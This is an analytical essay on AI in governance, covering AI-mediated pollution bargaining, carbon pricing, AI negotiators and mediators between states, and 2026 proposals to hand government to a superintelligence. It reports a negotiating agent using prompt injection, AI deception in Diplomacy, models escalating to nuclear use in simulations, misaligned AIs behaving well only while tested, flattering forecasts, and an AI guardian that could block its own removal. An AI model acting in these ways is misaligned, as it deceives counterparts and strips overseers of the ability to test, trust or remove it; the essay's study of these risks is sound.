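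An AI may not have to know exactly how much each side gains or loses, because the two-person theorem applies only if the possible values overlap. If good monitoring established that the factory gains between 80 and 110 and the neighbours lose between 120 and 180, a price of 115 would suit both sides in every case. Similarly, if an AI could show that every resident loses more than 0.101, the all-or-nothing contract would work, because nobody could credibly refuse. Better measurement of smoke and its effects could plausibly settle many disputes this way.

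When residents do differ, though, the AI has to find out which of them have asthma, how many hours they spend at home and how much they mind the smell. That requires their medical records, location data and probably years of private conversation. Krier thinks privacy technology can protect this information. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, would let a resident prove that a doctor had certified her asthma without showing the rest of her file. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out one person's data from the total.

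These tools protect the information a person gives, but they don't give her a reason to be honest, and no certificate shows how much she minds the smell. A personalised bill also reveals some of what the technology hides, since anyone who sees that she owes 0.25 knows that she is sensitive to smoke. Krier imagines a health insurer's agent looking at a customer's eating habits and offering her a discount for buying less sugar. A commenter on the essay at Cosmos Institute pointed out that the insurer would then have access to her diet and exercise data.

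A mediator might learn something about one resident's losses from the other residents' claims. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, studied a polluting plant whose neighbours' losses are related, for instance because they all depend on how toxic the smoke is. The mediator can then compare each claim with the others and, in a large town, achieve the right outcome. But in his best schemes, residents who report a high loss receive money only if every other resident reports one too. Few people would accept compensation on those terms, so the paper is better evidence that the impossibility result is fragile than that a town could use such a scheme.

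Pigou's tax needs much less personal information, because it depends only on the total harm. The government could study a random sample of residents whose answers don't affect their own bills, so they would have little reason to lie. Lehrer and Neeman make a similar distinction between statistics about a population, which surveys can supply, and facts about particular people, which are harder to get. If privacy matters, this is a strong argument for using AI to measure harm for a tax rather than to bargain. But the tax does not by itself compensate anyone, and the government has to be trustworthy with the money.

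Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose that each polluter pay or receive money according to how far its actions differ from the market average, at a rate tied to results that everyone can observe. In their model, this leads to the efficient outcome without anyone disclosing private information.

Even with complete information about everyone, a deal would not hold if each party gained by breaking it. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies that replace workers with AI reduce the spending that other companies depend on. They would all be better off if they automated less, but each does better by automating, no matter what the others do. Free negotiation doesn't change this, so they would need an outside authority to enforce an agreement.

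### The price of a ton of carbon

A government that chose Pigou's approach would still have to decide what counts as harm, and the United States has tried to do this for greenhouse gases. The social cost of carbon is a dollar estimate of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, including lost crops, flooded property and higher air-conditioning bills. Federal agencies have used it mainly to judge whether new regulations are worth their cost, not to set a tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how the official figure changed.

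| Official estimate | Whose harm counted | Discount rate | Cost per ton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, first Trump administration | United States | 7% | $1 |
| 2019, first Trump administration | United States | 3% | $8 |
| 2021, Biden administration | Whole world | 2.5% | $89 |
| 2023, Biden administration | Whole world | 2.5% | $140 |
| 2023, Biden administration | Whole world | 1.5% | $380 |

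The 2019 figures are in 2016 dollars. The others are in 2020 dollars and refer to emissions in 2030. The rise from $89 to $140 came largely from newer research. The bigger jumps came from whether harm to foreigners is counted and which discount rate is used, two choices that climate modeling can't settle. The discount rate sets how quickly the present value of a loss falls the further in the future it occurs. At a rate *r*, a loss of *D* in *t* years counts as *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today.

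The same choices could reverse the decision about the factory. Suppose its smoke causes illnesses that appear after 20 years, and half the residents live across a national border. The factory still gains 100 now. The table shows the harm in today's money. The pollution should stop only if this harm exceeds 100.

| Discount rate | All 1,000 residents count | Only the 500 on this side count |
| --- | --- | --- |
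| 1.5% | **111** | 56 |
| 2% | **101** | 50 |
| 2.5% | 92 | 46 |
| 3% | 83 | 42 |
| 7% | 39 | 19 |

Everyone in this example agrees about which illnesses occur, who gets them and when, so an AI with perfect foresight would not reduce the disagreement.

Forecasting could settle part of the discount rate, which economists often write as *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. The growth rate of income per person, *g*, is a factual matter. *η* measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer, and *δ* measures how much less a person's welfare counts merely because she lives later. Somebody has to choose *η* and *δ*, just as somebody has to choose the weight on equality in an AI-designed income tax. With growth of 1.5 percent and *δ* at zero, *r* is 1.5 percent if *η* is 1 and 3 percent if *η* is 2.

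Somebody also has to decide which harms to include. Climate models often leave out the output lost when people work in the heat. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of this loss. The $41 is five times the whole official estimate of $8, although the two figures cover different parts of the world. An AI would be useful here because it could search for neglected harms much faster than a committee.

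The American government has largely stopped using the measure. President Trump ordered a review of it in January 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*, the White House later told agencies to price emissions only where the law requires it, and expected such cases to be "few to none". In those cases, agencies should follow a 2003 circular that uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and focuses on domestic effects. The Environmental Protection Agency then proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants without putting a dollar value on the climate damage, Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*.

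In February 2026 the administration went further and revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which was the basis for federal climate rules. It claimed this would save $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) found that the administration's own analyses put the repeal's costs at between hundreds of billions of dollars and more than $1.4 trillion. Some states still use the social cost of carbon. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that it appears in the Virginia governor's new energy plan.

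The single-digit estimates of 2019 came from different assumptions, not new climate science. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first Trump administration used models similar to those behind the Obama administration's much higher figures, but counted only harm within the United States and applied discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. An industry that wanted to influence an AI-run carbon tax would have little reason to tamper with the AI, because it could lobby for a discount rate of 7 percent and the AI would then correctly calculate a very low tax.

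### Unequal wallets and harms that are not for sale

Bargaining avoids an official price, but people with more money can offer more. If the residents around the factory are poor and can spare only 0.05 each, they can raise 50 between them, however much the smoke hurts them. Giving them the right to clean air helps, because the factory then has to pay them. But Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell such a right cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. Trucks routed to pay the lowest clean air fee would tend to go through poor streets.

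He replies that governments could give everyone a basic agent or credits to pay for one, much as they provide public defenders. He also argues that easier organising would help the poor most, since the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and demand a joint price from a polluter who now pays them nothing. In his proposal, courts and elected legislatures would decide which rights each party starts with, and some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, would go to a vote in which everyone counts equally.

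Krier's best reply is the coalition, if it can get around the problem of private information. The free agent is a weaker reply, because it gives a poor resident a good negotiator without giving her anything more to negotiate with. Krier also mentions direct redistribution, which would help more, but he mostly has computing credits in mind. One reader doubted that the agents would even be equal, since the gap between the best AI and a basic one could be much wider than that between two human lawyers.

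The system would change how money influences decisions. In Krier's example, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party has to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access, and they receive the money. This would be an improvement on quietly bribing one official. But the beach still closes if he offers enough, whereas under an honest council his wealth would make no difference.

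Many people also think that some things should not have a price. One reader wrote that much of this pricing is already possible, and that people hate it. Krier accepts that bargaining has limits. Nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen, so the state has to forbid such acts outright. It also has to enforce the contracts that agents make.

Almost everyone agrees that the right to cause a catastrophe should not be for sale, but the case of the child with asthma is harder. Her parents could accept the clean air fee and let the diesel trucks through, and she would breathe the fumes while they kept the money. People who are not yet born have no agent to demand payment for them. A legislature could forbid sales that harm children or set a pollution limit that no payment can raise, but it would then be deciding which harms are tolerable, a kind of decision Krier hoped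 to take away from planners.

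## Automated negotiation between states

AI could negotiate for each government in a dispute between states, or mediate between them. If a town can't reach a deal with a local factory, it can ask a court or a legislature to settle the matter. Two states that dispute a territory have no such authority above them, and they may fight if their talks fail.

### Why states fight when a deal exists

War is costly, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why leaders can fail to reach it. States have private information and an incentive to lie about it, and they can't commit to keeping a deal. The stakes may also be indivisible, as with a holy city, but Fearon thought this explained much less.

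Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each of two states, A and B, and a war would cost each side 10. If both think A has a 60 percent chance of winning, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if A believes its chance is 85 percent and B still believes it is 60 percent, A wants at least 75 and B will give at most 70, so no split is acceptable to both.

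If *p*<sub>A</sub> is A's estimate of its chance and *p*<sub>B</sub> is B's estimate of the same thing, a deal exists only when

100 × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) ≤ 10 + 10.

The two governments therefore don't have to agree about who would win, as long as their estimates are within 20 percentage points of each other. An AI forecast that both trusted could help a lot by bringing those estimates closer together. If it lowered A's estimate from 85 to 75 percent, A would accept 65 and a deal would be possible again. But governments often disagree because one of them knows something the other doesn't, and a forecast based on public information wouldn't include that information.

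### Secrets and neutral systems

Suppose A may have a secret weapon that would raise its chance of winning a war from 60 to 85 percent. B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A has it. If B offers 75, A will accept with or without the weapon, and B will keep 25. If B offers 50, A will accept only if it has no weapon, so B has a 70 percent chance of keeping 50 and a 30 percent chance of fighting a war worth 15 − 10 = 5 to it. The lower offer gives B an average of 36.5 rather than 25, so B does better to make it and accept a 30 percent risk of war.

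A can't prevent this by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say so even if it didn't. Showing the weapon to B's generals might help them build a defence. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general problem that people who share information can't be sure the other side will use it only for their mutual benefit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI system, unlike a person, could credibly commit to erasing what it has learnt.

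A neutral AI could therefore inspect A's arsenal, tell B only whether the weapon exists, and delete the rest. B would offer 75 if the weapon existed and 50 if it didn't. There would be no war, and B's average payoff would rise from 36.5 to 42.5. However, the AI would need physical evidence, because a government that would lie to its enemy would also give the mediator false blueprints.

Some governments would be better off without such a system. If B thought the weapon 60 percent likely, it would offer 75 to be safe, so an unarmed A would get 75 by keeping quiet. The mediator would reduce that to 50. Refusing the inspection wouldn't help, because an armed A would have agreed to it, so B would conclude that A was unarmed. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games an informed AI leaves a party worse off than having no AI, because the AI has an incentive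 to disclose what it knows and can't credibly stay silent. In those games, committing in advance to reveal nothing removes the loss.

### Promises and indivisible stakes

Even if neither side has secrets, a deal can fail if one expects the other to break it. Suppose A is rearming, and its chance of winning a war will rise from 60 percent to 90 percent next year. A offers B 35 today, which is more than the 30 B expects from fighting now. But next year a war would be worth only 10 − 10 = 0 to B, so A could return and demand nearly everything. If A can't commit to keeping the deal, B may prefer to fight now, while its odds are better.

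If state A promised state B that it would stop rearming, AI could check satellite images and trade records for signs of cheating, which would give B time to respond. But a system that checks 1,000 sites a month and wrongly reports a violation in 1 percent of checks would raise about 120 false alarms a year. Inspectors would have to find any real violation among them, and B would still need a way to punish it.

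An AI agent could also carry out the punishment, for example by imposing sanctions when A breaks the agreement and lifting them when A complies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that agents could make complex conditional promises credible in this way, but warns that they could do the same for extortion and brinkmanship. The promise is credible because nobody can easily call it off, but that would be disastrous if the system had misread a satellite image.

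Indivisible stakes are partly a commitment problem too. If states A and B won't share a city, they could draw lots for it, with A having a 60 percent chance of winning. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war, but it depends on the loser then handing over the city.

Alternatively, one side could take the city and give up something else. A negotiation with ten issues and four options on each has 1,048,576 possible packages. A team of diplomats can examine only a few of these, while software could score them all if each government honestly reported how much each issue mattered to it. But the software could not make a government accept compensation for a place its citizens consider sacred.

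### The seabed model

Diplomats were already using a computer model to reach agreement in the 1970s. At the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, governments had to decide what companies would pay to mine metals from the international seabed. India wanted an initial fee of $60 million per site and the United States wanted no fee, according to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. The dispute also appears in *Law of the Sea Conference*, part of LitCharts' study guide to the handbook.

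Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model of what a mine would earn under different terms. The Indian delegates learned from it that their fee would make mining almost impossible, because companies would have to pay it about five years before they had any revenue. At a 15 percent annual cost of capital, $60 million grows to about $121 million in that time. The American delegates, who had got most of their figures from mining companies, learned that some initial fee was affordable. Both countries changed their positions.

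Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four negotiations that used computer models. He found that a model could suggest joint gains and help define the agenda if it appeared independent and credible. It also let negotiators save face, since they could say that the model had convinced them and so avoid conceding to an opponent.

The seabed talks are encouraging evidence that AI government could decide more accurately and be less influenced by money. A shared calculation corrected mistakes on both sides and made the American delegates less dependent on figures from an industry with a stake in the outcome. But delegates can use a model to settle an argument even if its forecasts are poor, and companies did not start mining the seabed commercially for decades. The United States also voted against the finished treaty in 1982, largely because of its rules on seabed mining.

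The International Seabed Authority (2022), which regulates seabed mining under the treaty, commissioned a later MIT model to advance talks on payments, but this model met more resistance. DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020) reported complaints that the model assumed a much higher cobalt price than the price at the time. Cobalt and nickel made up more than half of some companies' projected revenue, so this assumption could strongly affect how much they could afford to pay. The International Seabed Authority also left the costs of environmental damage out of the analysis, which made mining look more profitable to the world than it would be. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reported that delegates were still working on provisions of the mining rules.

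### Agents that bargain

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War. They make promises to one another in private, which the rules don't enforce, and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games against people online. It combined a language model with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game.

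In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites the Diplomacy research as evidence that AI can negotiate impressively but has a troubling tendency to deceive. The game encourages deception because players often win by betraying an ally at the right moment. Cicero's success therefore shows that AI can bargain well for one side, but it is weak evidence of whether AI would produce lasting agreements.

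*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, covering ordinary business negotiations. In a competition run from MIT, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals than colder agents, but got worse terms in the deals they reached. Dominant agents got better terms but created less value for the two sides together. In the lease and job negotiations, where the sides could trade one issue for another, warm agents earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

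A government might prefer an agent that makes war more likely. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90 percent of the time, and the deal is worth 55 to state A. A cold agent reaches a deal only 70 percent of the time, but that deal is worth 65. If the talks fail, A goes to war, an outcome worth 50 to it. A then averages 54.5 with the warm agent and 60.5 with the cold one, so it would choose the cold agent even though the risk of war rises from 10 to 30 percent.

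The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. This is the same trick of planting commands that can fool an AI mediator. But the other agents rated their dealings with that agent among the worst in the competition. Between states, the trick could do serious harm, because if state B learnt that state A would accept 50, it would never offer 70.

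The best overall agent prepared carefully before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop opponents from reading its plans. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and the other side's satisfaction. This suggests that preparation and security matter more than aggression, at least when the other side can walk away.

### AI as a mediator

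Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI as a mediator. In each of 164 disputes, a person played an online seller and another AI played a customer angry about a basketball shirt. They argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had written about each other.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
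| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

Chance could easily explain these differences. The AI did calm the sellers, and it used 38 percent of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. It also seemed to find more joint gains when the two sides cared about different things, though the evidence for this was borderline.

Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued each issue, so they didn't have to deal with private information, which is probably the hardest part of mediating between states. Trained diplomats would also be stronger competition than untrained online workers.

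A mediator may also have to choose between fairness and agreement. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, suggests that an AI mediator might reduce states' incentives to go to war, but notes that a party may reject a plan it dislikes. In the territorial dispute, if a mediator gave A only 40 because B had the better legal claim, A would reject the proposal because it expects 50 from war. A mediator that aims only to prevent war would have to offer A at least 50, which rewards military strength over the better legal claim.

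### Climate negotiations in simulation

Climate policy involves many states, and each would like the others to bear the cost. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation with economies fitted to real data, in which a separate AI agent controls each region of the world. The regions negotiate every five simulated years, then invest, trade and cut emissions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a comparison of two ways for regions to negotiate emissions cuts. In the bilateral version, each region offers to cut its emissions by a certain share and asks another region for a cut in return. A region that accepts several bargains must make the largest cut it agreed to. In the other version, regions form a club with a common minimum cut, and members charge tariffs on goods from outsiders. If the club requires a 40 percent cut and an outsider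 cuts 10 percent, the tariff on the outsider's goods is proportional to the 30-point gap.

The two procedures led to substantially different climate and economic results from the same starting economy. The club also sustained itself in the versions researchers tested, because the tariffs made staying outside expensive. These results are useful evidence about how to design an agreement, and producing such evidence is perhaps a better use of AI than replacing the negotiators. But a real government would have to be willing to tax an ally's exports, and the ally could retaliate or lobby for an exemption.

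In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and Pröschel (2023) want the simulation to include social factors and the groups that influence governments from within, and they favour binding promises that depend on what others do. A country could promise to cut emissions by 30 percent if the others cut theirs by at least 20 percent, so it would not risk acting alone. This resembles the all-or-nothing contract for residents who pay a factory to stop polluting, and it has the same difficulty if countries can gain by pretending to care less than they do.

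### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises have given more worrying results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national decision-makers. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though they chose peaceful actions more often.

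Payne ran 21 games in which newer models led two nuclear-armed powers. Every turn, each model judged the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
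| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games. Both times it had chosen an extreme action short of all-out war, and a random accident built into the simulation raised that action to the maximum.

The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. When they became less aggressive, they reduced the violence without giving anything up. This would be a serious defect in a negotiator, because a deal in Fearon's bargaining range usually requires someone to accept less than they demanded.

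GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of game also had different storylines. But diplomats often set deadlines to force a decision, so they should find out how an AI adviser reacts to them.

The game may have made the models look more belligerent than they would be in talks. They communicated by announcing intentions and could not exchange draft settlements, and every game ended with a winner. Newer models have since replaced all three.

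*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models more broadly, using 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, wrote the scenarios, asked the models to choose from a list of actions, and repeated every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They threatened to do so in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

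The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked once would not know whether asking again would have produced the opposite advice. The models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

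On arms control, two of the models declined to cooperate about 70 percent of the time when their only options were to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions, as most negotiators would.

Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results can't show whether people would do better. They do summarise an earlier simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. It is safest to conclude that a government can learn little about how an AI would behave in a crisis from how it performs in commercial bargaining.

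### What diplomats use it for

Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026) and APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) both report that on 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy who negotiates over the war in Ukraine, said AI helps him prepare for talks. According to APN, he said that one can ask an AI what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make it better reflect Russia's position and concerns.

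Here AI assists an advocate, which places it on the drafting rung of the ladder. It may help a negotiator find a text that meets both sides' needs, or argue more skilfully for what he already wants.

24 Kanal's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) noted that Dmitriev did not say which models he uses. APN pointed out that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, an American company's model. If a diplomat gives a foreign firm's model his draft terms, the firm's staff or home government might be able to read them.

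Peace mediators are also learning to use AI. *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026), an Open Knowledge Foundation newsletter, announced a course for them. There appears to be no public record of an AI negotiating a treaty for a state without a person in charge, or of two hostile governments sharing a neutral AI mediator.

### Treaties that software drafts or checks

AI could draft treaty text, check it against earlier agreements and look for contradictions between language versions. But diplomats sometimes leave a clause vague because neither government could defend a precise one at home. An AI that cleared up every ambiguity might reopen disputes that the negotiators had agreed to leave alone. It would be safer to have it flag vague passages and let people decide which to keep.

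AI might also help to check compliance while protecting secrets. A system at a weapons site could read detailed sensor data and report only whether the number of warheads was within the limit. Both sides would have to inspect the system's hardware and software, since whoever built the system might have rigged it to give the wrong answer.

A treaty limiting military AI would be much harder to verify than one limiting missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in a crisis. Its owner could also replace it after the inspectors leave.

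### Unequal negotiators and shared suppliers

States with better AI might win better terms. The MIT competition didn't test this directly, because every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. But better instructions alone made a large difference, so a much more capable model would probably give an advantage too.

The bargaining range limits how much a weaker negotiator can lose. If war would give A 50 and A knows this, even a brilliant opponent can't get it to accept 45. The greater danger is that a stronger AI changes A's beliefs. If it convinced A that its chance of winning was 40 percent instead of 60, A would accept anything above 30. A poor country may therefore need an independent forecaster more than a clever negotiator.

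The two sides might also use the same supplier, which could help them if it gave both the same forecast. But chatbots' answers tend to flatter their users. Suppose A's true chance is 60 percent, but the model reports it as 72 to A and 48 to B. A then wants at least 62 and B will give at most 58, so the flattery leaves no deal that both would accept.

A shared supplier could also learn both sides' lowest acceptable terms. It could sell that information, pass it to its own government, or steer many negotiations slightly in its own favour without bribing any diplomats. Governments could protect their secrets by running separate copies of the AI on their own computers, but this wouldn't reveal a bias that the supplier had built into every copy.

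Many treaties need a legislature's approval after the negotiators agree. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If A's parliament rejects anything below 72 and B will give at most 70, there is no deal, even though the two governments could agree on 60. An AI could estimate the votes in advance and look for concessions on other issues that would win over reluctant legislators.

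Ratification keeps the final decision with people, but they can often only accept or reject the whole text. A package that software has assembled from a million possibilities may be very hard to reopen, because changing one clause could upset the balance of the others. Legislators would have more influence if they set the priorities before the search began and could see the best alternatives to the chosen package. Doing this openly would reveal the government's priorities to the other side, so they might have to do much of it in secret.

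## Handing government to a superintelligent AI: the proposals of 2026

When software puts together a treaty, the legislators who vote on it still have the final say. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI companies argued about whether humans should one day give the final say to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at almost everything. The idea that they should became known as handoverism.

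Much of the debate refers back to *Against Against Handover*, an essay that Scott Alexander published in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. As Parekh (2026) explains, Alexander separates two ideas that critics often treat as one. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, holds that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best.

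Successionists and supporters of handover define success differently. If AIs flourished for a million years while humans died out, a successionist could be satisfied, but a supporter of handover would call it a disaster. On the day of the transfer, however, the two might look the same, because in both cases an AI receives power and people may have no way afterwards to hold it to the purpose they gave it power for.

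Alexander also argues that the state is a service provider. On this view, people want safe streets, honest courts and benefits paid correctly, and it matters little whether a human or a machine provides them. This is persuasive for much of government. The Australians who received false debt notices under Robodebt wanted the right figure, and few would have minded if a computer had produced it.

But people can usually dismiss a service provider. A town that hires a better water company loses nothing important as long as it can hire another one later. If the town could never replace the company, and the company also decided how much water each household deserved, the company would rule the town. The comparison therefore supports a reversible handover much more strongly than an irreversible one.

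### The five proposals

Alexander's five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest, are "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Most of the names refer to older ways of dividing power. The table shows what those older models would imply if an AI filled the role.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Who could overrule | Could people undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
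| Kemalist AI | Elected humans, within limits the AI guards | The AI could overrule the humans | Only if the AI allowed its own removal |
| President Claude | One AI, as head of the executive | A legislature and courts | Yes, while they could still remove a president |
| Parliament of Angels | Several AIs together | Humans, if they kept a veto | Doubtful without that veto |
| Night Watchman | The AI on security, people on the rest | Nobody, on security | Probably not |
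| God | One AI, on everything | Nobody | Only if the AI agreed |

The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians. An AI modeled on that army would let politicians govern and would intervene only if they broke the basic rules. This reverses the third rung of the ladder from advice to command, where the AI decides and a person can veto its decisions.

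Whoever judges that the rules have been broken has the last word in a crisis, so this role is less modest than it sounds. The generals who took power in 1980 put a new constitution in place before they left. Elected governments eventually curbed the army, partly by putting officers on trial, which would not work on a superintelligence. A Kemalist AI would be easy to live with but might be very hard to abolish, since it could treat a vote to abolish it as a breach of the constitution.

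Many countries, including Albania, would have to amend their constitutions before an AI could become president. The AI would then face the ordinary checks on an executive. A court could annul its orders and a legislature could remove it. These checks might weaken in practice, because legislators who wanted to remove the president would need evidence of wrongdoing, and much of it would come from agencies that the president ran.

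A parliament of AIs could protect people against a flaw in any one of them if the AIs have different flaws. Suppose five AIs vote on a bill and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all five are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, no better than a single AI. Today a handful of companies train all the leading models, often on similar data, so the error rate for a majority of five AIs from five suppliers would probably fall between these two figures.

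"Night watchman" is an old name for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. Such a limited government ranks above a parliament that could legislate on everything, probably because a watchman has to be stronger than anyone it guards against. To stop every government and company from building a dangerous weapon or a rival AI, it would need more power than all of them. Nobody could then dismiss it or overturn its decisions, though it would make fewer of them than an AI president.

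In the strongest version of the proposal, Alexander imagines an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence. He says all we should do then is give it the prompt "Please arrange the universe as you see fit" (quoted in Zhou 2026, *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*). People could then regain power only by asking the AI for it, and it might agree if it really were benevolent.

### How sure people would have to be

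All five proposals assume that we could know the AI is aligned. Alexander claims only that his conclusion holds if this assumption is true, so objecting that nobody can know this does not refute him. But a government would need to know whether the assumption was true before acting on his conclusion, and how sure it should be depends on whether it could undo a mistake.

Suppose human government is worth 100 to a country, government by an aligned superintelligence is worth 130, and government by a misaligned one is worth 0. If the handover is permanent and the AI has a probability *p* of being aligned, the country gains on average only if 130*p* is more than 100, so *p* has to be above about 77 percent.

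Now suppose people have a probability *d* of noticing that the AI is misaligned and removing it after it has done 10 points of damage. A misaligned AI then leaves the country with 90*d* on average, and handover is worthwhile only if

*p* > (100 − 90*d*) / (130 − 90*d*).

| Chance of catching and removing a misaligned AI (*d*) | Confidence in alignment needed (*p*) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% |
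| 90% | 39% |
| 100% | 25% |

A government that was certain it could remove a bad AI could therefore justify trying one that was probably misaligned. These figures are invented, and 0 may be far too high a score for a misaligned superintelligence. If it killed everyone and we scored that at −1,000, a permanent handover would require more than 97 percent confidence that the AI was aligned. Making an AI a god or a night watchman therefore requires far stronger evidence than making it a president that a legislature can still dismiss.

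Passing tests may not provide such evidence. Suppose officials are 90 percent sure that an AI is aligned, and an aligned AI always passes their tests. If a misaligned AI would pass one time in ten, a pass raises their confidence to about 99 percent. But a misaligned AI that can recognise a test has a good reason to behave well until the test is over. If it would pass eight times in ten, a pass raises their confidence only to about 92 percent. Tests also cannot reproduce the situation that matters most, in which the AI actually holds power over a country.

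Officials could get around some of this if good behaviour learned in one setting reliably carried over to others. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported some success in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

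In the same work, when the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it scored better on the test but no better on separate audits. A government that saw only the test score could not have told the two kinds of training apart.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two publications are compatible because some training can carry over while most does not. Lindsey's admission is more credible because Anthropic would benefit commercially if people believed its models were reliably aligned.

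Lindsey also reported that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this. A good monitor would raise *d* in the formula, and building one may be easier than proving alignment in advance. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence even for today's models, and monitoring a superintelligence that governs a country would be much harder.

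### Resignation, self-determination and consent

Some people expect a handover without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. The man said he didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but he believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other option once it arrived. He feared that everyone might die even more than he feared AI rule.

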